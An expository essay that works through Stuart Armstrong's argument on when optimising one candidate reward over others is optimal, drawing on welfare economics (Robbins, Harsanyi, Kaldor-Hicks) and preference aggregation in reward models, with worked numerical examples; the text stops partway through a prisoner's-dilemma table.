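In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong argues that serving one objective and giving nothing to another can be an optimiser's best available policy, though it can look like a mistake. He argues that even someone who holds the neglected objective might agree to this policy in advance. He thinks people fear such policies because of particular things they know about their own values. He worries more about objectives that are directly opposed than about objectives that share limited resources.

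### A robot between two squares

In Armstrong's example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. Each turn, it can move one square or stay put. One reward function gives 1 for every turn the robot spends on the left square, and another gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and 49.9% to the right, and it can't find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, for an expected reward of 0.501 a turn. The right reward has no influence on this policy, although it is only 0.2 percentage points less likely to be correct.

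Dividing the time between the two ends would be fairer, but the robot would lose turns in the middle square, where neither function gives any reward. If it turned round as soon as it reached either end, each reward would average 0.25 a turn. Staying ten turns at each end would raise that to about 0.45.

Now suppose someone who wants only the right reward has to choose a policy before learning the probabilities. She knows only that the right reward is as likely to be slightly more probable than the left as slightly less. If the robot serves whichever reward is more probable, she has an even chance of getting 1 a turn or nothing. This averages 0.5, which is better than any way of alternating. She would therefore accept the policy, although she would regret it if she learned that the right reward was less probable. Someone who wants only the left reward would reason in the same way.

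If the default is a robot that stays in the middle, the right-hand reward is zero both by default and under the policy, so the robot neglects her objective but does not harm it. Turns are scarce here, which shows that scarcity can leave an objective with zero reward and still not push it below its default.

Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on the essay that the example also depends on the robot being unable to learn. If the robot could discover the correct reward by waiting ten turns in the middle, it would give up about 5 units of expected reward. It would then earn 1 a turn instead of an expected 0.501, and would make up the loss in about ten more turns. Armstrong agreed that an agent that can learn shouldn't act as if it can't.

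### When a supporter should refuse

The supporter of the right reward accepts the policy because her objective has an even chance of winning. If it had only a 10% chance, the policy would give her an average of 0.1 a turn, and she would do much better with a robot that alternated. Armstrong thinks this is the usual situation with human values. A learning system tends to favour simple explanations, and a simple proxy leaves out much of what people care about, so the right objective starts at a disadvantage. In the extreme case, it isn't among the candidates. He thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve.

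He had earlier suggested a way to bring the missing values in. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. It avoids the baby and smashes the vases, which its designers forgot to mention. They could instead present the baby as one example of things that matter, and let the robot estimate how many other objects people value. If it expects people to value one object in six, at 10 points each, a nine-turn route over two unknown objects has an expected score of

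$$-9 - 10 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx -12.3,$$

which is the best it can do. If the designers' repeated corrections suggest that the true figure is one in three, the robot chooses a route over only one object. It never needs to know which objects matter, but it does need to allow for the possibility that some of them do.

A supporter should also refuse if her objective is hard to raise. Giving people flourishing lives is much harder than raising a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives". An agent that weighs the two objectives by their probabilities will put its effort where the expected reward is highest. For example, a candidate objective with a 5% probability that can be raised by 100 a turn contributes an expected 5, while one with a 95% probability that can be raised by only 1 contributes 0.95. With enough candidates, some will be both easy to raise and not too unlikely, and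 the agent will spend its resources on those.

Armstrong's remedy is to put all the candidates on a common scale. If each runs from 0 to 1, the candidates in this example contribute 0.05 and 0.95, and the more likely one wins. He says this removes the problem entirely, though every standard way of rescaling adds small distortions of its own. That seems too confident. As one commenter noted, changing a reward's scale has the same effect on the best policy as changing its probability, so choosing the wrong scale is as serious a mistake as choosing the wrong probability.

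### Diminishing returns

The robot's two rewards pay the same on the millionth turn as on the first. To see what happens when they don't, Armstrong lets the next turn on a square pay

$$\frac{1}{\log n + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of turns the robot has already spent there. With natural logarithms, the reward falls to about 0.13 after a thousand turns and then hardly changes. He also discounts later rewards, which can represent a chance that the experiment ends on each turn. As long as the robot gives each reward some probability, its best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often. The reward for staying on one square shrinks towards zero, while the reward for going back to the other stays where it was.

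This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A robot that is 90% confident in the left reward spends about 3,000 turns on the left before it first visits the right square, and one that is 99% confident spends about $10^{42}$. If the experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each turn, even the 90% confident robot has only about a 5% chance of making that visit. Returns that diminish this slowly help the right objective only if the robot already considers it fairly likely.

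Armstrong thinks the returns on real values diminish faster. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. A small gain in friendship might make up for a small loss of fun, but a million times the gain would typically not make up for a million times the loss. He argues that if people's values were linear and the agent handled probabilities and scales correctly, people would have nothing to fear from a policy that served only the most likely objective.

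The agent also has to get the exchange rate between objectives right. Suppose it has 100 units to divide between two equally likely objectives, one linear and one equal to the square root of the units it receives. It gives the linear objective 99.75 units and the square-root objective 0.25. A commenter worried about this kind of result, and Armstrong again recommended rescaling. If both objectives run from 0 to 1, the square-root objective gets 25 units, which is enough for half its maximum value.

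### Squares that pay both rewards, or pay one and cost the other

Armstrong then adds squares that affect both rewards at once. One pays 0.7 to the left reward and 0.5 to the right, and another does the reverse. At the original probabilities, the square that favours the left reward has an expected value of

$$0.501 \times 0.7 + 0.499 \times 0.5 \approx 0.60,$$

compared with 0.501 on the plain left square. The robot goes to the shared square and stays there. It would keep doing so until it was 62.5% confident in the left reward. A robot that pursued only the likeliest reward would still choose the plain left square and leave the right reward with nothing, so weighing all the candidates matters here.

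In another version, the extra squares pay 1.5 to one reward and −0.1 to the other. The robot chooses the square that pays 1.5 to the left reward, with an expected value of about 0.70. The right reward now falls below its default of zero, which is harm. Yet its supporter would still have accepted the policy in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7. In fact, she would have accepted any penalty up to 0.5. Prior consent is therefore compatible with harm, and a policy that everyone would have chosen in advance may still leave someone worse off than if the robot had done nothing. (Armstrong first called this case negative-sum, but dropped the term when a commenter pointed out that the rewards add up to more here than on the shared square.)

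The payoffs don't reveal whether the two rewards are competing or antagonistic. To tell, one would have to know what happens when resources grow.

### Flat and rounded boundaries

Armstrong sums up these cases by the shape of the Pareto boundary. Suppose an agent divides one unit of a resource between two objectives and maximises their weighted sum. If each objective's value equals its share of the resource, the boundary is a straight line, and the agent gives everything to whichever objective has the larger weight. If each value equals the square root of the share, the boundary is a quarter-circle.

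| Weight on first objective | First and second objective, linear value | First and second objective, square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0 and 1 | 0.706 and 0.709 |
| 50.1% | 1 and 0 | 0.709 and 0.706 |
| 60% | 1 and 0 | 0.832 and 0.555 |
| 90% | 1 and 0 | 0.994 and 0.110 |
| 99% | 1 and 0 | 1.000 and 0.010 |

Changing the weight from 49.9% to 50.1% moves the outcome from one end of the flat boundary to the other, but barely changes it on the rounded boundary, where both objectives get about 71% of their maximum. Rounding gives little protection against a large error in the weight, since an objective with a 1% weight still gets only 1% of its maximum. It also doesn't prevent harm if the default is already on the boundary. Starting from an even split, giving the first objective a 60% weight lowers the second from 0.707 to 0.555.

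Abram Demski (2019) objects in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective. A weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one objective against another, and doesn't reserve any share of the resources. Suppose the right objective has a weight of 40% and three rivals have 20% each, with each objective scored from 0 to 1. An outcome that scores 1 on every rival and 0 on the right objective gets 0.6 overall, while the reverse gets 0.4. In the worst case, the right objective needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any influence on the choice. Demski expects real candidate objectives to overlap more than this, because a system would have learned them all from the same evidence about people.

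Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if value is roughly linear in resources. If the right objective falls steeply when some key ingredient disappears, the agent has a strong reason to keep that ingredient. He works this out in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), where an AI knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. Some variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for other things to have value. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a variable is necessary, letting it fail reduces the expected value of the things that might depend on it by about a tenth, so the AI will do that only for a large gain elsewhere. If the AI considered only the worst case, it would refuse the trade whatever the gain, even if just one variable in a trillion trillion were necessary.

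Armstrong concedes this does not protect a variable the AI has never considered. An AI that knows only about world GDP and human survival has no reason to protect happiness. A commenter adds that averaging may be the wrong approach if an opponent decides which variables matter. Someone who lays landmines will put them where the vehicle is likely to drive, so the driver has to plan for an adversary rather than for the average case.

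An agent that serves several candidates also wastes resources on values that people turn out not to have. Wei Dai raised this in the comments on the 2019 essay and warned that the waste could be astronomical. Armstrong thinks people could accept it, especially if human values have diminishing returns to resources. If an agent splits its resources equally among ten candidates and only one is correct, people get 10% of the possible value if value is linear in resources, but 32% under the table's square-root rule. Even then, most of the value is lost, so his argument depends on how much worse the alternative would be.

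### Why the boundary cannot bend inward

Middle outcomes can also be worse for both objectives than a gamble between the extremes. In *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, an AI gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It could make "stapleclips", which count partly as both, but a stapleclip might need more material than either. Suppose that turning all the material into paperclips scores 1 on the paperclip objective and 0 on the staple objective, that the reverse holds for staples, and that stapleclips score 0.4 on each. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives an expected score of 0.5 on each objective, so the AI has no reason to make stapleclips and will make only paperclips or only staples.

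Without gambles, the boundary of possible outcomes would bend inward at (0.4, 0.4). But an agent can choose between policies at random, which is why Karwowski and colleagues find that the attainable set is convex. These gambles replace any inward bend with a straight line, so the boundary for expected returns is always flat or rounded outwards. This applies only to averages, because after the coin toss one objective is fully met and the other is not met at all.

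Increasing returns have the same effect. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather toss a coin for all of it than accept half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare and expects the boundary to bulge outwards unless two sets of values are complete opposites.

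Tomasik's main example is a dispute between two groups whose goals look opposed. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. If total victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, an even chance of winning is worth 50 to each side. But the welfarists could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik suggests that this compromise might be worth about 60 to each side. The numbers are only illustrative, but the compromise is possible because people who disagree sharply about an issue can care about different parts of it. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* also includes a diagram of two value systems that are opposed on one dimension and agree on another.

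The boundary's shape also depends on what options exist. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* considers someone choosing among projects with scores on two independent properties. A project in the top tenth on both is about as rare as one in the top hundredth on a particular property. If scores are normally distributed, a project at the 90th percentile on both beats one at the 99th percentile on one property and average on the other, with a total 2.56 standard deviations above average against 2.33. If scores are lognormal, so that the best are many times better than the rest, the specialised project beats the balanced one, with typical totals of 11.2 and 7.2. An agent choosing from such a list would favour extremes even though the two objectives were not opposed.

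### Interactions that diminishing returns can soften

In a comment he later withdrew, Armstrong distinguished weak negative interactions between objectives, where raising one makes the other harder to raise, from strong ones, where raising one lowers the other. He added that diminishing returns reduce the effect of weak interactions but can't solve strong ones.

Suppose A and B pump water from the same aquifer and share a budget of ten units. A's pumping lowers the water table, so each unit A takes makes B's water 10% more expensive. If A takes five units, the other half of the budget buys B only 3.33. If value is linear, the total is 8.33, and an agent that weighs A and B equally would do better by giving all ten units to one of them. If value is the square root of the water received, an even split of the budget gives a total of about 4.06, compared with 3.16 for giving it all to one. Diminishing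 returns make it worthwhile to serve both, even though A's pumping still makes B's water more expensive.

Now suppose B loses 1 for every unit A holds, while A's own value is the square root of its holding. An agent that weighs them equally gives A only a quarter of a unit, because any more would benefit A less than it hurt B. B loses 0.25 instead of the 10 it would lose if A had everything. So diminishing returns can limit the damage from a strong interaction, but they can't prevent it, since B is worse off as soon as A gains anything. If B's loss were also the square root of A's holding, an agent that favoured A at all would give it all ten units.

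This example is also a problem for Armstrong's claim that flat boundaries are more common between antagonistic objectives than between independent ones competing for resources. The boundary is rounded when A's value is a square root and B's loss is linear, even though the objectives are antagonistic, and it is flat when A and B merely compete for ten units of constant value. The shape therefore depends on how value changes with resources, not on whether the objectives are opposed.

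The antagonism in his own example, between maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, may also be only partial. A negative utilitarian objects to additional lives because of the suffering in them. If flourishing lives could be free of suffering, the two objectives would conflict much less.

### Gaining resources and spending them

Flo, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, worried that limited resources would make most interactions between rewards negative. Armstrong replied that people can gain together under resource constraints, as they do in most of the economy, and that the real problem is antagonistic preferences. A commenter then distinguished gaining access to more resources, which can benefit everyone, from spending them on one objective, which leaves less for the others. Armstrong answered that spending is generally zero-sum, not negative-sum. The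 commenter agreed, and decided that the worry had really been about losses from fighting over resources, which a single agent with several objectives doesn't face.

Even without a fight, however, one objective may gain nothing. Suppose the stock grows from 10 units to 20. If the agent's value is linear in resources and it slightly prefers A, it gives A all 10 units at first and all 20 later, so B gets nothing either time. If value instead rises with the square root of resources and A has a 60% weight, B's share grows from about 3.1 units to about 6.2. B gains from growth only if A's objective has diminishing returns or something else limits how much goes to A, as property rights do in an economy.

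The commenter also wondered whether it mattered if interactions were mostly positive until they reached a resource limit and negative only after that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe something similar, and Armstrong's answer about spending doesn't contradict it. If spending is zero-sum, one agent can harm another at the limit even if their preferences aren't opposed.

### Whether the rarity of pure conflict matters

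If antagonism is the real problem, it matters how common antagonism is. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that situations of purely conflicting interest are rare among possible games. If two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games. Interests conflict purely only when one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's, which happens in 6 of these games. In the other 138, there is at least one pair of outcomes for which both players prefer the same one.

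Adding players makes pure conflict even rarer. If B wants the opposite of what A wants, and C wants the opposite of what B wants, then A and C want the same thing. A third player therefore usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the remaining player. Even two players with reversed rankings may gain by cooperating if one can do the other a large favour while giving up little.

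The count is weak evidence about the actual world because it treats every combination of rankings as equally likely. On that assumption, identical rankings are exactly as rare as reversed ones, at 6 in 144. If each agent has three actions, there are nine outcomes, and the probability of either falls to 1 in 362,880. By the same reasoning, colleagues would almost never want the same result. But neither people's objectives nor the situations they find themselves in are random. Two candidates for one job, or two sides in a lawsuit, are in conflict because of how they came to be in that situation and how it rewards them.

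Scarcity can also turn merely competing objectives into a game of pure conflict. If A and B must divide ten units in whole numbers and waste nothing, there are eleven possible outcomes, and B's ranking of them is the exact reverse of A's. If the rankings were random, this would happen about once in 40 million cases. Yet any two people who must divide a fixed amount are in this position, even if neither minds the other doing well.

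Dafoe and colleagues also say they believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world, but they don't count real cases. They do show that work on conflicting interests received around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent research in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers. Economists may have better reasons for their choice of subject, but citation shares don't measure how often conflicts occur.

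If outright opposition is rare, that suggests most conflicts have some other source, and competition for limited resources is the obvious candidate. The rarity of opposition therefore doesn't support the view that it matters more than scarcity. A better argument for Armstrong's view is that opposition can make a conflict worse. In the ten-unit example, a competing B could lose only what it held, while an antagonistic B could lose more as the stock grew. Armstrong has this danger in mind when he says that antagonism is especially worrying if the future could contain fates worse than extinction.

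## Whether adding up utilities reveals a conflict

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can miss a conflict, because an option that harms one objective can still have the higher total. Armstrong at first called his harmful square negative-sum, but a commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* pointed out that it gives 1.4 in total (1.5 to one reward and −0.1 to the other), while the shared square gives only 1.2 (0.7 and 0.5).

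Armstrong replied that whether something is negative-sum depends on the default outcome. That is true, but the default doesn't affect which square has the higher total. If the default for each reward is $x$, both totals fall by $2x$, and the harmful square is still 0.2 ahead. Giving the two rewards different defaults also lowers both totals by the same amount.

The commenter proposed checking for a "negative min" instead, where the worst-performing objective ends up below its default. With a default of zero, the lowest change is 0.5 on the shared square and −0.1 on the harmful one, so the minimum correctly ranks the shared square higher.

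As the commenter noted, a negative minimum among the agents' changes in utility is a much weaker condition than a negative sum. If total utility falls, at least one agent must have lost. But an agent can also lose when the total rises, as when 999 agents gain 1 each and one agent loses 900, which raises the total by 99.

### Three ways to count the same ten units

In the ten-unit example, A and B start at (2, 4). A first takes the four spare units, which gives (6, 4), and then takes everything B has, which gives (10, 0). The table shows three ways of adding up their values.

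| Value of a holding | Total at (2, 4) | Total at (6, 4) | Total at (10, 0) | B's change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit for both | 6 | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| Square root of the units for both | 3.41 | 4.45 | 3.16 | −2 |
| 1 per unit for A, 3 per unit for B | 14 | 18 | 10 | −12 |

In the first row, the total rises from 6 to 10 while A uses up the slack, then stays at 10 while A takes B's four units. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell (6, 4) from (10, 0). In the other two rows, the total ends below where it started. With square roots, it falls because the last units A receives are worth less to A than the units B gives up were worth to B. With B's value tripled, each unit A takes from B lowers the total by two.

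B loses four units in every row, so the rows differ only in how we count. If each of B's units is worth $k$ times one of A's, the total falls only when $k$ is more than 2. The result also depends on the default. If each agent's value is the square root of its units but B starts with one unit instead of four, the total rises from 2.41 to 3.16, although B again loses everything.

B's change is negative in all three rows, and it would be negative on any scale that gives a larger holding a higher number. B's ranking of outcomes and a default outcome to compare against are enough to show that B lost, but working out whether the total fell also requires knowing how quickly each agent's value levels off and how A's points convert into B's.

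The sum of two agents' utilities is least informative when their objectives are opposed. If each unit A holds is worth 1 to A and −1 to B, the total is always zero. If each unit is instead worth −0.5 to B, the total rises from 1 to 5 as A goes from 2 units to 10, even though B's utility falls from −1 to −5.

### Comparing A's gain with B's loss

The economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could supply the factor of three in the table. Robbins (1932) was attacking a popular argument for redistribution. Its supporters reasoned that the more income people have, the less they value a little more of it. A pound must therefore mean less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted that a person values further units of a good less as he gets more of it. But that is a fact about how one person ranks alternatives, and the conclusion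 compares the satisfaction of two people.

He argued that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B might each claim to be more satisfied, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

Robbins then imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call this hateful, he wrote, but we couldn't show that it was wrong. In the square-root row of the table, the total falls from 3.41 to 3.16, but if A's value is multiplied by ten, it rises from 16.1 to 31.6. Counting A's value for about 15% more than B's is enough to remove the fall.

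Robbins wanted to keep the assumption that people are equally capable of satisfaction. He thought it convenient, and believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. But he regarded it as a convention that has to be justified on practical or moral grounds, because science can't justify it. He added that even a proven rise in total satisfaction wouldn't show that anyone ought to bring it about.

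Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, asks which friend would enjoy the concert most. He explains how this is possible by assuming that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so that how well off a person is depends on the resources available to them and on characteristics such as their upbringing and genetic make-up. We know little about these laws, so we will make mistakes, especially about people whose background is very different from our own, but Harsanyi argues that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He admits that some cases are hard, such as judging whether the admirers of a very esoteric art form enjoy it as much as they claim.

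Rough comparisons are good enough when the answer isn't close. If B needs its four units of water to live and A wants to fill a swimming pool, nobody has to decide whether a unit is worth fifty or five hundred times as much to B. But rough comparisons are too imprecise when a 15% adjustment reverses the result. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends more exact comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If everyone's smallest perceptible increase counted the same, utilities would have a common unit. Robbins would presumably have called the assumption that they count the same another convention.

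### What choices can settle

Choices between gambles can settle part of the problem. In the cake example, Alice would rather have half a cake for certain, worth 20 to her, than toss a coin for all of it, which is worth 15 on average. Harsanyi explains that such choices give differences in one person's utility a clear meaning. We can also use them to find out which row of the table describes B. If B's value is linear, B doesn't care whether it gets four units for certain or an even chance of eight or none. If B's value is the square root of the number of units, B prefers the certain four, which are worth 2 against an average of 1.41.

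However, B would make exactly the same choices if all its values were tripled. An agent's choices between gambles therefore show the curvature of its utility but not how its units compare with another agent's. Harsanyi's appeal to a shared psychology may help in comparing people's utilities, but it offers little for machines. Multiplying all of a robot's rewards by three does not change its best policy or show that it wants anything three times as much.

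Armstrong proposed rescaling the objectives to fix their mismatched scales, and one commenter pictured this as making each of them run from 0 to 1. This removes the factor of three, because tripling an objective also triples its maximum. But the new scale depends on which outcomes are possible. A change from (2, 4) to (10, 0) takes away all four of B's units. If either agent could use all ten units, this change raises the total for a linear A and B from 0.6 to 1. If B has no use for more than four units, its original four are worth the maximum of 1, and the same change lowers the total from 1.2 to 1.

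### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding up utilities starts from preferences over lotteries, which are options whose result depends on chance, rather than from feelings. He opens his 1955 paper on it, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by noting that the naive idea of adding up utilities that we can measure by intuition had not withstood criticism.

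Karni and Weymark set out the theorem in a paper on relative utilitarianism, which adds utilities after rescaling them. Suppose that each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, as does an observer who ranks options on behalf of society. If the observer's ranking also respects unanimous preferences, the observer must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on AI design, applies the theorem to a system that has to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more.) According to the essay, a system that does anything other than add up suitably scaled utilities can make a choice that is bad for everyone.

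Suppose a robot can either toss a coin to decide whether Alice or Bob gets a whole cake, or give each of them a few crumbs. The toss is worth 15 on average to each of them, and the crumbs are worth 1. But suppose the robot scores each final outcome by how well the worse-off person does. The toss always leaves someone with nothing, so it scores 0, while the crumbs score 1. The robot therefore hands out the crumbs, even though both people prefer the toss.

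The robot could avoid this by taking each person's average first and then using the lower of the two, which would give the toss a score of 15. But it would then rank a coin toss between two outcomes above both outcomes, each of which scores 0, and no expected utility maximiser can do that. Someone who thinks a fair lottery has value of its own may be happy to give up the axiom that rules this out. The theorem shows that we have to choose between this axiom, the unanimity condition and rules based on the minimum.

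The theorem also does not fix the weights. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the original version allows some people's utilities to count for more than others'. If A's utility counts for more than B's and value is linear, maximising the weighted sum gives A all ten units.

Giving each person's utility equal weight requires a further argument. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, distinguish the expected-utility argument from two others that Harsanyi gave. One assumes that each person's utility contributes separately to social welfare. The other is based on what people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position in society.

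Someone with an equal chance of being A or B would expect 3 units at the default, (2, 4), and 5 at (10, 0). She prefers (10, 0) if she values units linearly, but the default if she values them by their square root, because its average is then 1.71 and that of (10, 0) is 1.58. In the linear case, like the supporter in Armstrong's example, she agrees in advance to a policy that leaves her four units worse off if she turns out to be B.

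### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Other economists tried to avoid comparing different people's utilities. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces this work to a dispute in the late 1930s over the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper and cost landlords money. Roy Harrod had argued that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins held that doing so had no scientific basis. Nicholas Kaldor answered that economists needn't compare utilities, because they could ask whether the consumers gained enough to compensate the landlords fully and still be better off.

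In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared adding up satisfactions to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights, and there is no reason to prefer one set of weights, including equal weights, to another. Hicks took up Kaldor's test and considered an economy less than optimal as long as some change would leave the gainers better off even after they had compensated the losers.

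A's move from (2, 4) to (10, 0) passes this test, because A could return four units to B and still hold six. The move passes in every row of the table, including the two where total value falls, because the test counts units of the resource and not how much anyone values them. Moving from (6, 4) to (10, 0) fails, because A would have to give back all it had taken. In this example, the test detects whether a change puts spare resources to use, but not whether B has lost anything.

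The compensation is hypothetical. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should actually receive it was a political question, on which economists as such had nothing to say. Hicks also thought that no generally acceptable principle could settle when to pay. But he warned that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" large enough to discredit sound policy, and he urged economists to consider every reform together with some scheme of compensation.

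Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the test can also give contradictory results when there is more than one good, a problem Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose that one policy gives Adam two loaves and Eve one cheese, while another gives Adam one loaf and Eve two cheeses. Each would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of the same thing. If society switches to the second policy, Eve can give Adam a cheese. She still has one cheese, as she did before the switch, and he is better off with a loaf and a cheese. If society switches back, Adam can give Eve a loaf. He still has one loaf, and she is better off with a loaf and a cheese. Each policy therefore counts as an improvement on the other.

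Scitovsky therefore also required that the reverse change fail the test. Paul Samuelson thought this was still too weak, because the result could depend on how each policy happened to divide the goods. He wanted the best combinations of utility that society could reach after the change to lie entirely beyond those it could reach before.

Adding up gains and losses in money has a similar problem. Feldman lists some conditions under which it is consistent, such as having only one good or unchanging relative prices. The ten-unit example has one good, so the problem doesn't arise there. It may well arise when a change affects many goods and people want them in different proportions.

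### When the winners do pay

Adding up utilities is much easier to justify when the agents actually compensate each other. Suppose A and B both value money at a constant rate, and a change gains A 8 and costs B 4. The total gain is 4. If A pays B 6, each of them ends up 2 ahead. Payments can make everyone better off whenever the total is positive, because the agents can share the net gain. If the total is negative, no set of payments can do this, since payments only move money between the agents.

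The same transfer works for the ten units. If A takes all ten and then gives B six, they end at (4, 6), each with two more than at the start. In Armstrong's example, if rewards were transferable, moving 0.7 from the left reward's 1.5 to the right reward would leave them at 0.8 and 0.6, both higher than the 0.7 and 0.5 from the shared square.

This is a defence of adding up whatever the agents can transfer, which isn't always utility. In the square-root row, moving to (10, 0) lowers the total utility, but rejecting the move for that reason would rule out going on to (4, 6), where both agents do better than at the start. In the robot example, the harmful square has the higher total, but nobody can transfer reward that comes from the robot being on a particular square. Taking turns may be a substitute for transfers. If the robot spent long periods on each of the two extreme squares and lost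 few turns travelling between them, it would earn nearly 0.7 a turn for each reward. That is higher than the right reward on the shared square and about equal to the left reward there.

Paying compensation can also use up some of the gain. Hicks pointed out that almost any form of compensation, such as a change in taxes, will affect production, so one has to judge the reform and the compensation together. If half of whatever A sends to B is lost on the way, A must give up eight units to restore B's four. That takes A back to 2, so the reform has achieved nothing. Hicks expected this to rule out many measures that seemed to offer a small gain.

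If B only wants A to hold less, A can compensate B only by giving up its gains, unless B also cares about something else that A can provide. Even if B is competing for the units, it needs some assurance that A will compensate it, since A has no reason to do so once it holds all ten. An agreement made in advance would have to bind A, or B would have to keep some way to penalise A for breaking it.

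### Averaged preferences in AI training

Developers who train one language model on many people's preferences face the same choice between averages and minimums. Suppose nine people in ten prefer answer style X to the present style, Y, by 1 point, and the tenth prefers Y by 5 points. Switching to X raises the average by 0.4 points, so a system that maximises the average will switch. The average doesn't show that the tenth person loses five times as much as anyone else gains.

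Reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers, which makes matters worse. In a common model of such choices, a person who values X by $d$ points more than Y picks X with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

On this model, the nine pick X 73% of the time and the tenth picks it less than 1% of the time. If the developers pool all the choices, X wins about 66% of them. A single reward model fitted to the pooled choices will score X about 0.66 points above Y, which is more than the true average difference of 0.4.

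If the tenth person loses 50 points instead of 5, the average change is −4.1, so even someone who cared only about the average should keep Y. But the fitted reward still favours X by 0.65 points. The tenth person was already choosing Y nearly every time, so the larger loss barely changes the pooled choices. Pooled choices can therefore hide a minority's loss even when it outweighs everyone else's gain.

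The calculation also compares utility between people, which Robbins objected to. More consistent choices count as stronger feelings, so a rater who is merely careful will appear to care a lot, and a distracted rater will appear indifferent.

A possible remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group and maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar rule, known as maximin, for judging societies. Harsanyi points out that such a rule needs a different kind of comparison from a sum. Adding utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because moving one person's zero changes the total for every option by the same amount. Identifying who is worst off requires comparing people's levels of utility, which depend on where each person's zero is set.

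Choices between answers reveal only differences in reward, so they don't determine where each group's zero lies. Suppose the majority's reward goes from 0 under Y to 1 under X. If the minority's reward goes from 0 to −5, maximin selects Y. If we add 10 to both of the minority's rewards, they become 10 under Y and 5 under X. The lowest reward in either group then rises from 0 under Y to 1 under X, so maximin selects X. Both versions fit the minority's choices equally well.

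Even with a meaningful zero, raising the lowest level can harm someone. If A and B move from (2, 4) to (7, 3), the lowest level rises from 2 to 3, but B loses a unit. Rawls's rule depends on how well off the worst-off person ends up, not on whether anyone has lost.

Measuring each group's change from the default, as the commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested, avoids the problem of arbitrary zeros. Adding 10 to the minority's reward leaves its change at −5. The groups' units also don't affect whether the smallest change is negative, though they do affect comparisons between the sizes of two groups' losses. The developers still have to decide how to define the groups, because each group's reward is an average that can hide losses within the group.

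However, a ban on negative changes gives every group a veto when it is used as a decision rule. If a million people would gain a great deal and one would lose slightly, the change is forbidden unless somebody compensates the loser. The rule also protects whatever people have in the default outcome. For example, A can never get a second unit without B's consent if the default is (1, 9), but that same division counts as a harm to A if the default is an even split of (5, 5).

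## Which measures show a conflict that sums miss

Adding two agents' utilities discards the difference between them, and one agent's gain at the other's expense appears only in that difference. Game theorists and AI researchers have proposed several measures that keep this difference. The measures differ in what they count as a conflict, and some miss cases that others detect.

### Splitting a game into common and opposed parts

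A game assigns each player a payoff for every combination of the players' choices. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every two-player game into two simpler games. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' payoffs, then

$$(u_1, u_2) = \left(\frac{u_1+u_2}{2},\ \frac{u_1+u_2}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{2},\ \frac{u_2-u_1}{2}\right).$$

In the common-interest game, both players receive half the sum, so they always agree on which outcome is better. In the zero-sum game, player one receives half the difference and player two receives the negative of that.

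In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

| Player one, player two | Payoffs | Common part | Player one's zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
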